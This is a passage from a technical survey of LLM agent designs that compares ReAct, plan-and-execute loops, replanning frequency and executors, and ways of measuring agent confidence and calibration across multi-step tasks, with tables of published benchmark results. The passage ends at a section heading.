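*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) uses labels to save time as well as money. To find out how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, an agent needs two searches and a calculation. Neither search depends on the other, so the paper's system, LLMCompiler, runs both at once and starts the calculation when it has both results. The planner writes a dependency graph, which lists the tasks and the results each one needs. Ordinary software then starts each task as soon as those results are available.

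On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, LLMCompiler with GPT-3.5 took 3.95 seconds per question, while ReAct took 7.12. LLMCompiler also cost less than a third as much, with about the same accuracy. On film recommendations, which need eight independent searches, it was 3.7 times as fast as ReAct. The gain depends on having independent steps. In Mei Davis's case, the agent could look up pet beds and office chairs at the same time, but only after finding her order.

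On WebShop with GPT-3.5, LLMCompiler succeeded on 48.2% of requests and ReAct on 19.8%. Kim and colleagues observed that ReAct tended to buy before it had enough information, while LLMCompiler opened every product its search found, typically ten. They had given LLMCompiler a tool for doing this, so its higher success rate may come more from the thorough search than from planning.

### A failed step and a new plan

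LLMCompiler can also send its results back to the planner, which then writes a new graph. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, as in 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. In each round the system proposes partial solutions and keeps the promising ones, so it can't plan the next round until the current one is finished. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved about 75% of 100 games. An earlier method that ran the same search sequentially solved 74% and took almost three times as long.

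Replanning can also correct a plan that has gone wrong. The table shows how a planner-executor agent might do this on the Colorado question, given the observations in ReAct's example.

| Plan | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | A short introduction to the orogeny |
| First | Name the area, using that text | Fails, as the text doesn't mention the eastern sector |
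| Second | Look up "eastern sector" on the same page | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| Second | Search for "High Plains" | Fails, as the name covers two regions |
| Third | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| Third | Give the answer | The task ends |

Without a new plan, the second step would have passed an empty or invented place name to the next search. Replanning works here because both failures are visible and the agent can search again. If the search had returned only the wrong High Plains, nothing would have prompted a new plan. Yusuf Rossi's second exchange also failed visibly, but by then no plan could undo the first exchange.

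The agent makes the same four tool calls as ReAct, plus calls to write the plans. A separate planner helps more on longer tasks, where an agent can lose track of what it has done and what remains.

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a system that updates its plan as the executor works, using WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of working websites. Their example is a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first plan can only be to open the list of contributors, identify the top one and follow them. Once the executor has opened the list, the planner puts the person's name into the next plan, so the plan also serves as memory.

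The planner and executor were both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of tasks each combination completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 23.63 |
| Trained, one plan per task | 29.63 | 43.63 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24 | 53.94 |
| The same, with reasoning before each plan and action | not tested | 57.58 |

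Adding an untrained planner lowered the trained executor's score by 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues think the plans were confusing because the planner lacked information about how these particular websites worked. A trained planner improved the scores of both executors.

To create example plans for the training, GPT-4o worked backwards from records of successful runs, writing a plan that would have produced each one. Asking a stronger model to write plans without these records wouldn't have helped much, since it hadn't seen the websites either. GPT-4o then wrote another 15,000 plans in the same style, a third of them for the kinds of task the planner had failed.

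Replanning added about 10 points for the trained executor and 15 for the untrained one. Static plans had failed mostly on tasks that depend on what a page turns out to contain, such as finding the most recent pending order. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the replanning version was also trained on examples of revised plans.

A planner and an executor can also check each other. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the software compares their interpretations of the current observation. If they disagree, it lists the differences and prompts both to re-examine the observation before the action runs, without assuming that either is right. This can catch a misreading before it causes a failure, unless both make the same mistake.

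### How often to replan

Erdogan and colleagues tried only the two extremes, planning once and replanning after every action. They acknowledged that replanning so often is slow and suggested letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied the range in between. They describe the decision as a comparison of benefit and cost. Let V(c, p) be the reward that an agent can expect from context c onward if it follows plan p. The benefit of planning is the expected value of

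V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)

over the new plans that the model might write. This benefit usually grows as the old plan goes out of date, and it can jump after a surprise.

The cost of planning has three parts: the tokens, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing course too often. The researchers model instability as proportional to f(1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans, so frequent planning does the most damage when the plans are poor. The agent should plan only if the benefit exceeds the total cost. The agents never calculate the benefit or the instability. The researchers could measure the token cost, though, and in some training runs they penalized the agent for each token of a plan. Those agents learned to plan less often and write shorter plans, and they scored about as well.

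The main test was Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. Llama 3.3 70B played 100 games in each condition: never planning, planning at every step, or planning every two, four, eight or more steps. Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan every time or not at all.

They therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing the game and learning from the rewards. A comparison model went through the same two stages without any plans.

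| Model | When it planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, both stages of training | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both stages of training | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chose to | 0.210 | 10,819 |

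For the 70B model, planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, yet earned less reward and barely more than never planning. These differences in reward are small for 100 games, but a second test shows how too much planning can do harm. When agents searched a network and could see only the part nearby, those that planned at every step doubled back the most and reached the target less often than those that planned less. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

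The best interval between plans depends on the model and the task, so a designer can't assume the four-step interval from Crafter will work elsewhere. In the network search, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with one only at the start, than with frequent plans.

The trained 8B model narrowly beat the 70B model, but the comparison isn't fair because only the 8B model had practised the game. Comparing the two fully trained 8B models is more informative. Choosing when to plan raised the reward from 0.298 to 0.387. The model needed the examples to learn this. With reinforcement learning alone, it planned far too much and scored below the 0.274 earned by a similar model that never planned.

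These results seem to conflict with *Plan-and-Act*, in which replanning after every action helped a great deal. The instability term suggests one explanation. Erdogan and colleagues trained their planner on the websites in question, which probably made its plans better and frequent changes less harmful. A single click can also replace everything on a web page, while a step in Crafter often changes very little. They tested no schedule between never replanning and replanning after every action, so replanning less often might have done even better.

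Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge how the trained agent's plans turned out. The agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither finished the other 39% in that time nor had a good reason to abandon them, so its written plan was only a rough guide to what it would do.

People could still steer the agent by writing the plans themselves. On its own, it never finished Crafter, which requires collecting a diamond. It succeeded after about 20 attempts when a person told it to find iron, place a crafting table and a furnace close together, make an iron pickaxe and then go east for the diamond. Models trained only on the examples, without reinforcement learning, followed such plans less reliably.

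## ReAct and planning compared on the same tasks

Scores from separate papers are a poor guide to whether ReAct or planning works better, because the papers differ in their models, prompts and tools as well as the loop. Several experiments from 2026 keep the model and tasks the same and change only the loop. Planning wins in some of them, ties in another, and loses when a very small model uses it without training.

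### Giving a ReAct agent a plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares plain ReAct with two ways of adding a plan. In the first, the model writes a plan that stays in the context of an ordinary ReAct loop, so the agent can read it at every step but is free to ignore it. In the second, software enforces the plan by calling the model for one part of it at a time.

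The comparison used three open-weight models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two sets of web tasks, WebArena and Mind2Web.

Software checked whether the ReAct agents followed their plans by trying to match each planned step to an action in the trajectory. A run passed if the steps it matched appeared in the planned order, with any number of extra actions in between. For example, an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop could still pass if it had to try two countertops. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

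| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The full range is 12.1% to 67.9%. The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out WebArena and the lowest SWE-bench figure.

Agents followed long plans much less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Longer plans have more steps to miss, which explains some of this drop. DeepSeek followed 37% of its four- and five-step plans, which implies that it followed each step about 80% of the time. At that rate, it would follow about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the 21% it did follow. But Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, far more than the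 extra steps can explain.

The measure is rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the software agreed with each of them about as often.

An agent may be right to leave its plan if it has learned something that makes the plan obsolete, but in one ALFWorld run the agent just got stuck. Its plan was to find a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the garbage can. The agent checked the fridge, then found a tomato on the countertop. It spent the last 15 of its 20 recorded actions at the microwave, opening it, closing it and trying to heat the tomato, and never went to the garbage can.

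Having the plan in the context made little difference to success. Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, it raised the score in six and lowered it in six, always by less than five points.

### Letting software run the plan

Oota and colleagues built four executors, which are programs that control how the agent carries out a plan:

- The predefined executor follows a fixed plan and never revises it.
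- The sequential executor revises the rest of the plan after each step if necessary.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals, gives each to a separate worker and combines the results.
- The search executor writes up to four alternative plans and tries each one from a fresh copy of the environment. A model then picks the best trajectory without knowing which ones succeeded.

These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percent:

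| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| ReAct with a plan in the context | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 5.3 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 |
| Search | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |

The paper's headline gains compare ReAct plus a plan with whichever of the four executors did best on each benchmark. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Enforcing the plan did much less on its own. The predefined executor, which enforces a plan most strictly, did worse than plain ReAct on everything except ALFWorld.

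The hierarchical executor also didn't win on SWE-bench by completing its plans. In the run for which Oota and colleagues report completion, DeepSeek planned almost 14 pieces of work per task, completed about two, and finished the whole plan on only 0.5% of tasks. Dividing a large job into smaller ones may have helped more than carrying out every part.

The ReAct baseline may also have been weak. DeepSeek's 44% on ALFWorld is below the 57% that PaLM averaged with ReAct in 2022, although PaLM had worked examples in its prompt. The newer agents could take at most 24 actions per task, and by default the software dropped their earlier thoughts from the context. MiniMax's results suggest that dropping thoughts can hurt performance, and it probably hurts plain ReAct more than an executor that stores the plan in software. An ordinary ReAct agent that keeps its thoughts might therefore trail the executors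 by less.

### How much comes from extra attempts

Search also has the advantage of several tries at each task. To measure this, Oota and colleagues ran plain ReAct three times per task and had the same kind of judge pick the best trajectory.

| Tasks and model | One ReAct run | Best of three ReAct runs, chosen by the judge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
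| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 57.7 |

On SWE-bench, repeated ReAct runs matched search, so the alternative plans seem to have added nothing beyond the extra tries. The hierarchical executor's lead on SWE-bench also shrank to about three points for both models when compared with three ReAct runs. Search kept a large lead on ALFWorld and WebArena.

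But search requires an environment that can be reset. An agent serving Mei Davis couldn't process her return, undo it, process the exchange, and then keep whichever worked out better. It could only search in a simulation of the shop, or over steps that change nothing.

The models were also bad at choosing an executor. When they picked one for each task, they scored below the best single executor in eleven of the twelve combinations. Shuffling their choices among the tasks would have worked about as well. Showing DeepSeek eight example tasks paired with suitable executors raised its ALFWorld score from 66% to 81%, but the gains elsewhere were much smaller. A perfect choice for every task would have helped little more than running the best executor three times, so a designer can probably test the executors once and use the best one throughout.

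Judging the plans in advance didn't help either, so a plan that looks good is weak grounds for confidence that the agent will succeed. Another model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's grade and task success never exceeded 0.18. The plans that DeepSeek wrote for the ReAct loop had an average grade of 2.84, as high as any method's, but that method had the lowest success rate of those graded.

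### Checking every action against a formal model

An ALFWorld agent can recover from most bad actions, but bad actions are fatal in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes 50 tasks in ordinary language and pairs each with a hidden formal model that lists the conditions and effects of every action. Software can use the model to check whether an action is possible, whether a plan reaches the goal, and whether the task can be solved at all. Ten tasks have no solution.

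In one task, two servers handle batches of web traffic, and the agent has to put all the traffic on the first server and switch off the second. The rules forbid switching off a server that still has traffic, so an agent that starts by switching off the second server fails immediately. The shortest plan has four actions: remove the batch from the second server, assign it to the first, assign a waiting batch to the first, and switch off the second.

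The researchers tested two settings. In the offline setting, the model reads the whole description and either writes a complete plan or declares the task impossible. In the online setting, an agent can use tools to read the rules and check the current state, and it takes one action at a time. The first impossible action ends the attempt, but a misspelled or otherwise malformed call only returns an error.

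Four models tried every task with six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 episodes. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each solved, and omits one of the offline methods.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: direct answer | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Offline: chain of thought | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
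| Offline: Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Offline: criticize and revise | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Offline: search over partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Online: ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Online: Reflexion | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Online: ReAct with a critic | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

GPT-4o has the best result both offline (77.5%) and online (40%). The best offline result was chosen from more methods, so it is fairer to compare the offline direct answer with online ReAct. In that comparison, offline leads by 5 to 17.5 points across all four models.

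Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose these older models, which lack built-in reasoning, because the prompting methods were designed for such models. The scores therefore don't measure what a current agent could do.

The experiment was also too small to detect any but large differences between methods. Each method ran once per task, and no difference reached statistical significance, which required at least 25 points offline or 22.5 online after correction for the number of comparisons. With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it failed without it, and failed one that it had solved. That may well be a real improvement, but this experiment can't confirm it.

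The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Average success offline ranged from 17% to 61% across models, but only from 28% to 48% across prompts. Online, it ranged from 5% to 37% across models and from 19% to 23% across agent designs.

### Why the agents did worse online

An online agent should never have to do worse than an offline planner, because it can copy the planner's method. It can make four calls to collect the description, the objects, the rules and the current state, write a complete plan in its thoughts, carry out the plan, and then submit. For a plan with L actions, that takes

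4 + L + 1 = L + 5

calls. The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. A shortest plan always fits: if L is 15 or less, L + 5 is at most 20, and if L is more than 15, 3L is greater than L + 5. Every successful offline plan in the experiment also fitted within the limit. Nothing in these tasks happens by chance, so a plan that works on paper also works when the agent carries it out.

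The environment gave the agent everything it needed to do as well as the planner, so the online shortfall must lie in the agent, meaning the model together with its prompt and loop.

The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, counting only checks made since the previous action. In 58% of the episodes with any action, they never checked it at all. Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. The prompt included a warning that a single invalid move would end the episode and an instruction to check the state first if unsure. That instruction only works if the agent notices its own doubt, and these agents either didn't notice it or didn't act on it.

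Failing to look can't be the whole explanation, though, because the offline planners couldn't look at all and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan. The instruction in the ReAct prompt to propose one action at a time probably encouraged this. A current thinking model might work out a full plan before its first call, which would reduce the disadvantage.

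### Reflection, critics and impossible tasks

Two of the online designs added a self-check to ReAct. One of them, Reflexion, has the agent write lessons from its mistakes and reread them later. In this version, the agent wrote lessons only after malformed calls, because an impossible action ended the attempt before it could write one. It could therefore learn the correct format for a call, but it couldn't learn from impossible actions, which caused most failures.

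The critic was a separate call to the same model, which reviewed every proposed action before it ran. It received the same history as the agent and had no separate access to the state. With the critic, impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% for plain ReAct. Since each rejected proposal used up a call, the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15.0%.

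Across four models, these two designs tied with ReAct three times and did worse five times. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the results show no sign of one. The comparison did not test a critic that could query the state or one based on a stronger model.

The systems were even worse at recognizing impossible tasks, correctly declaring a task impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). The agents with a critic never did so. More than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball.

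These systems wrongly flagged a task as impossible in only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, and their flags were correct 32 times out of 33. A designer could reasonably escalate when a task is flagged, but couldn't take the absence of a flag as evidence that the task was possible.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator, ordinary software that blocks impossible actions before they run. The agent would then get an error message and another chance, though the researchers didn't test how often it would recover. A validator can only enforce rules that software can check, so it could block a second exchange on Yusuf Rossi's order but would have allowed the first, which was valid but the wrong action at that point.

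### The effect of training

Training can reverse the ranking of the two loops. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to play ALFWorld with either a ReAct prompt or a plan-execute prompt. With the plan-execute prompt, the model writes at every turn whether to keep or switch its subgoal, what the subgoal is, and the next action. It never writes a complete plan in advance. The table gives the percentage of games the model won.

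| Training method | ReAct prompt | Plan-execute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3 |

All four methods are forms of reinforcement learning, and they differ mainly in how they credit the steps that led to a win. HiPER, the paper's own method, credits the choice of subgoals separately from the choice of actions.

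Before training, the agent won about a third as many games with the plan-execute prompt as with ReAct, possibly because such a small model had trouble following the more complicated instructions. After training, plan-execute did better than ReAct with PPO and GiGPO and about the same with GRPO, where it scored 1.3 points lower but results varied too much between runs for that difference to be meaningful. The PPO comparison is the best evidence, because the ReAct score for GiGPO comes from an earlier paper. With PPO, the largest improvement was on games in which the agent must find an object and examine it under a lamp, where success rose from 37.5% to 73.5%.

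This fits Erdogan and colleagues' finding that a trained planner helped a trained executor and an untrained one hurt it.

### When one plan is enough

Some tasks don't require the agent to reconsider after every step. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that an agent answers by looking up facts, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google's headcount, identify Instagram's parent, look up the parent's headcount and compare the two numbers. It can plan all four calls before making any of them.

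One study compared a step-by-step agent with one that writes the whole plan first and makes a new one only if a call fails. Both can use the same history to decide what to do next, but the planner does so only after a failure. The two were about equally accurate on database tasks and on combined HotpotQA questions, including with newer models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The planner used a third to a half as many tokens.

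Otani and colleagues suggest that full plans looked fragile in earlier work because many of those agents had no way to replan. ReWOO, for example, would continue its plan even if a search returned nothing useful. But the agent in this experiment replans only when a call returns no valid result, so it could still accept a plausible fact about the wrong company.

### Why the results differ

The word "planning" covers something different in each study, and so does the cost of a mistake.

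| Study | Models | Form of planning | Effect of a bad action | Planning compared with step-by-step action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | Thinking models from 2026 | A plan in the context, or software that runs it | Usually a wasted step | Little change with the plan in the context; often better with subgoals or search |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Older models without built-in reasoning | A complete plan before any action | The attempt ends | Better |
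| Peng and colleagues | One very small model | A subgoal that can change at any turn | Usually a wasted step | Worse before training, mostly better after |
| Otani and colleagues | Four models, some with built-in reasoning | A complete plan, replaced after a failure | A failed lookup | Equal accuracy, fewer tokens |

An agent can learn by trial and error when a bad action only wastes a step. The formal tasks didn't allow this, which favored planning, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that just reporting the errors would have helped the online agents.

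The same model could find a plan almost worthless in one condition and useful in another because the conditions enforced the plan differently. A ReAct agent chooses its next action based on its whole context, and the plan is only part of that context. An executor that gives the model one subgoal at a time leaves it less to keep track of. It is unclear how much this helps a stronger model, since none of these experiments used the best models of 2026.

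### Choosing a loop

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to use ReAct for exploratory tasks and unfamiliar environments, and to plan first when the task is well defined or has parts that can run in parallel. It also describes a hybrid that plans at a high level and runs ReAct within each step.

The advice to plan well-defined tasks is sound. If the tools are known and the task only requires looking things up, the agent should write one plan and replace it when a call fails. For one or two lookups, planning saves too few tokens to matter, and ReAct is simpler to build.

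The evidence for using ReAct in unfamiliar environments is weaker than the usual advice suggests. In ALFWorld, where the agent doesn't know where anything is, plain ReAct had the lowest score for every model that Oota and colleagues tested. The agent can't plan every action in advance, but it can name the subgoals (find the tomato, heat it, throw it away) and work out how to achieve each one from what it sees.

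A hybrid of ReAct and planning looks like the best starting point for long tasks with several parts. The software should keep track of the current subgoal, because an agent that only has the plan in its context often drifts away from it. The designer should also compare the hybrid with several runs of plain ReAct at the same total cost, since extra runs accounted for much of the apparent gain on SWE-bench.

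For tasks with irreversible actions, the agent should plan at least through the last one it can't undo. It can use ReAct to collect facts, since a lookup changes nothing, but it should have the full list of changes before it makes the first one. With Rossi, the agent should have asked what else he wanted to exchange before calling the tool to exchange the keyboard.

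## Measuring an agent's confidence over many steps

In the formal planning tasks, the agents rarely checked the state, even though they were prompted to do so if they were unsure. Software can instead decide when the agent should check by comparing a confidence score with a threshold.

### Sources of a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The agent writes next to each action how likely the action is to be right, or how likely the whole task is to succeed. This works with any model and adds only one line per step. But models tend to state high, round figures. Lin and colleagues also point out that the figure comes from the same context as the action, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could influence both.

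Token probabilities need more access. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some providers let developers see these numbers. Let p_i be the probability of the i-th token the model wrote, given everything before it, and let L be the number of tokens. Three scores are common:

- Sequence probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, the chance of writing exactly this text.
- Perplexity is exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p_i). It equals 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as certainty falls.
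- Mean token entropy is (1/L) Σ H_i, where H_i = −Σ p_i(v) ln p_i(v), summed over every token v that could have come at position i.

Suppose a refund agent writes an action of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence probability is their product, 0.36. The average of −ln p_i is (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.693)/3 = 0.341, so the perplexity is exp(0.341) = 1.41. If each token had only one alternative, the three entropies would be 0.325, 0.500 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.506.

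If five other tokens share the remaining half of the third token's probability equally, the mean token entropy rises to 0.774. The other two scores stay the same because they use only the tokens the model wrote. Entropy can therefore detect uncertainty that they miss, as *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) explains. Some papers use "perplexity" to mean the logarithm of perplexity, which is 0.341 here. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) do so in *ReDAct*, and they found that token scores work better on the text of an action than on the reasoning before it.

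Sequence probability falls as the output gets longer. A tool call of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores 0.55. Perplexity and entropy average over the tokens, which removes most of this effect, but all three scores can indicate low confidence when the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer.

Measuring agreement among samples requires only the agent's text output, but the agent has to run the task several times. The basic measure is self-consistency's vote share. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that simple agreement measures fail when samples word the same answer differently.

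Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar dealt with this problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) by introducing semantic entropy. Their method samples several outputs, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

over the groups C. Two outputs belong together if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. P(C) is the total probability of the outputs in a group, or simply the group's share of the samples when token probabilities aren't available.

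Suppose the refund agent proposes a next step for Mei Davis ten times. All ten proposals are worded differently, but seven are to return the bottle and three are to exchange the other items. The semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples make the same mistake. If Yusuf Rossi's agent had proposed exchanging the keyboard in all ten samples, the score would not have revealed the problem. Actions are also harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues observe that different database queries may return the same result, and that identical calls may return different results if something changed in between.

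### Testing the signals on whole tasks

Researchers developed most of these signals for single answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested them on complete agent runs in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Three of the sets came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and covered a shop, an airline and telecom support.

They measured each signal with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a signal can do well on it and still be badly calibrated.

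| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to another model | Three more runs and three calls | 0.686 |

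These averages use the best-performing score of each type for every combination of model and task. That favors types with many variants, such as token probabilities, and nobody deploying an agent would know in advance which variant is best.

Token probabilities were the least dependable measure of confidence because the scores from a run's many turns have to be combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probability over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, but combining the same scores differently gave 0.228. Across all the token scores, models and tasks, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5, meaning that failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones.

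Like the search executor, the agreement scores suit only tasks that can be reset or simulated, because they required three more complete runs. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried resampling only the next action, which an agent can do before issuing a real refund. On the airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini, this gave an AUROC of at most 0.588.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show why multiplying the confidence scores of individual steps can fail, even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

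Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds only if the same fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each. Multiplying the two confidences gives 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each confidence is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

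In a refund, the coin could stand for whether the agent has understood the policy, which affects every step that relies on it.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both steps succeed if they are independent. In the second, ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 1 if the coin makes them succeed or fail together and −1 if it makes exactly one succeed. Each square root is the standard deviation of one step's outcome. It is largest when the step has a 50% chance of success and zero when the result is certain, so correlation matters most for uncertain steps. For the coin, both roots are 1/2 and the formula gives 1/4 + ρ/4, which is 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. For two steps that are each 90% reliable with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 0.855, compared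 with 0.81 if they were independent.

For longer tasks, correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the chance that every step succeeds. That chance is exactly the product of each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. Estimating the later factors takes a lot of data, since few runs get that far without a mistake.

All of this assumes that a failed step is final, so the task succeeds only if every step does. If the agent can recover from a wrong step, the task may succeed more often than the agent completes a flawless run. One could instead count a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. The exact product then holds by definition, but nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still be completed. It is simpler to ask the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed and compare that with the final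 result.

### Compounded overconfidence, dependence and recovery

Lin and colleagues measured how much each problem matters by giving Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each condition. They found dependence between steps only when the model answered GSM8K questions in one shared context. In that condition, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 84%, the product of its actual accuracies was 37%, and the model answered all four questions correctly in 42% of the chains.

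Dependence between steps accounts for the five points between 37% and 42%. The 47 points between 37% and 84% come from overconfidence at each step, compounded by multiplying the scores. Correcting the step scores would therefore have helped far more here than modelling the correlation.

Results on unrelated questions are unlikely to depend on one another, so Lin and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per game. The game includes a planner that can calculate how many actions remain, and they counted a step as wrong if it increased that number. Qwen had a 62% chance of reaching step 20 without a wrong step, while multiplying its accuracy at each step gave only 49%, so the steps did tend to succeed or fail together.

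Agents in these games also often lost after recovering from an error. After an agent's first wrong step, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length about 60% of the time, but Qwen won only 10% of the games in which it made an error, and Llama won 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute these low win rates to the steps the agents spent undoing their errors. Average confidence in the first wrong action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama, so a threshold of 80% would have missed many of these errors.

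### A calibration measure for the whole run

Lin and colleagues define the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to test forecasts that an agent makes during a run. At chosen checkpoints, which can be every step, the agent gives the probability that the task will succeed. TC-ECE pairs each forecast with the final result, so a three-step run that fails after forecasts of 60%, 80% and 90% produces three pairs, all with the result 0.

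The rest works like ordinary expected calibration error. Sort the n pairs into bins by forecast, let n_m be the number in bin m, and compute

TC-ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |success rate in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

Pooling the checkpoints like this can hide errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at 50 early checkpoints and 50 late ones, but 80% of the runs succeed in the early group and 40% in the late group. The overall success rate is 60%, so the bin contributes no error, although the forecasts are 20 points too low early on and 20 points too high later. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, the average forecast minus the success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence.

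### Stated confidence against the step number

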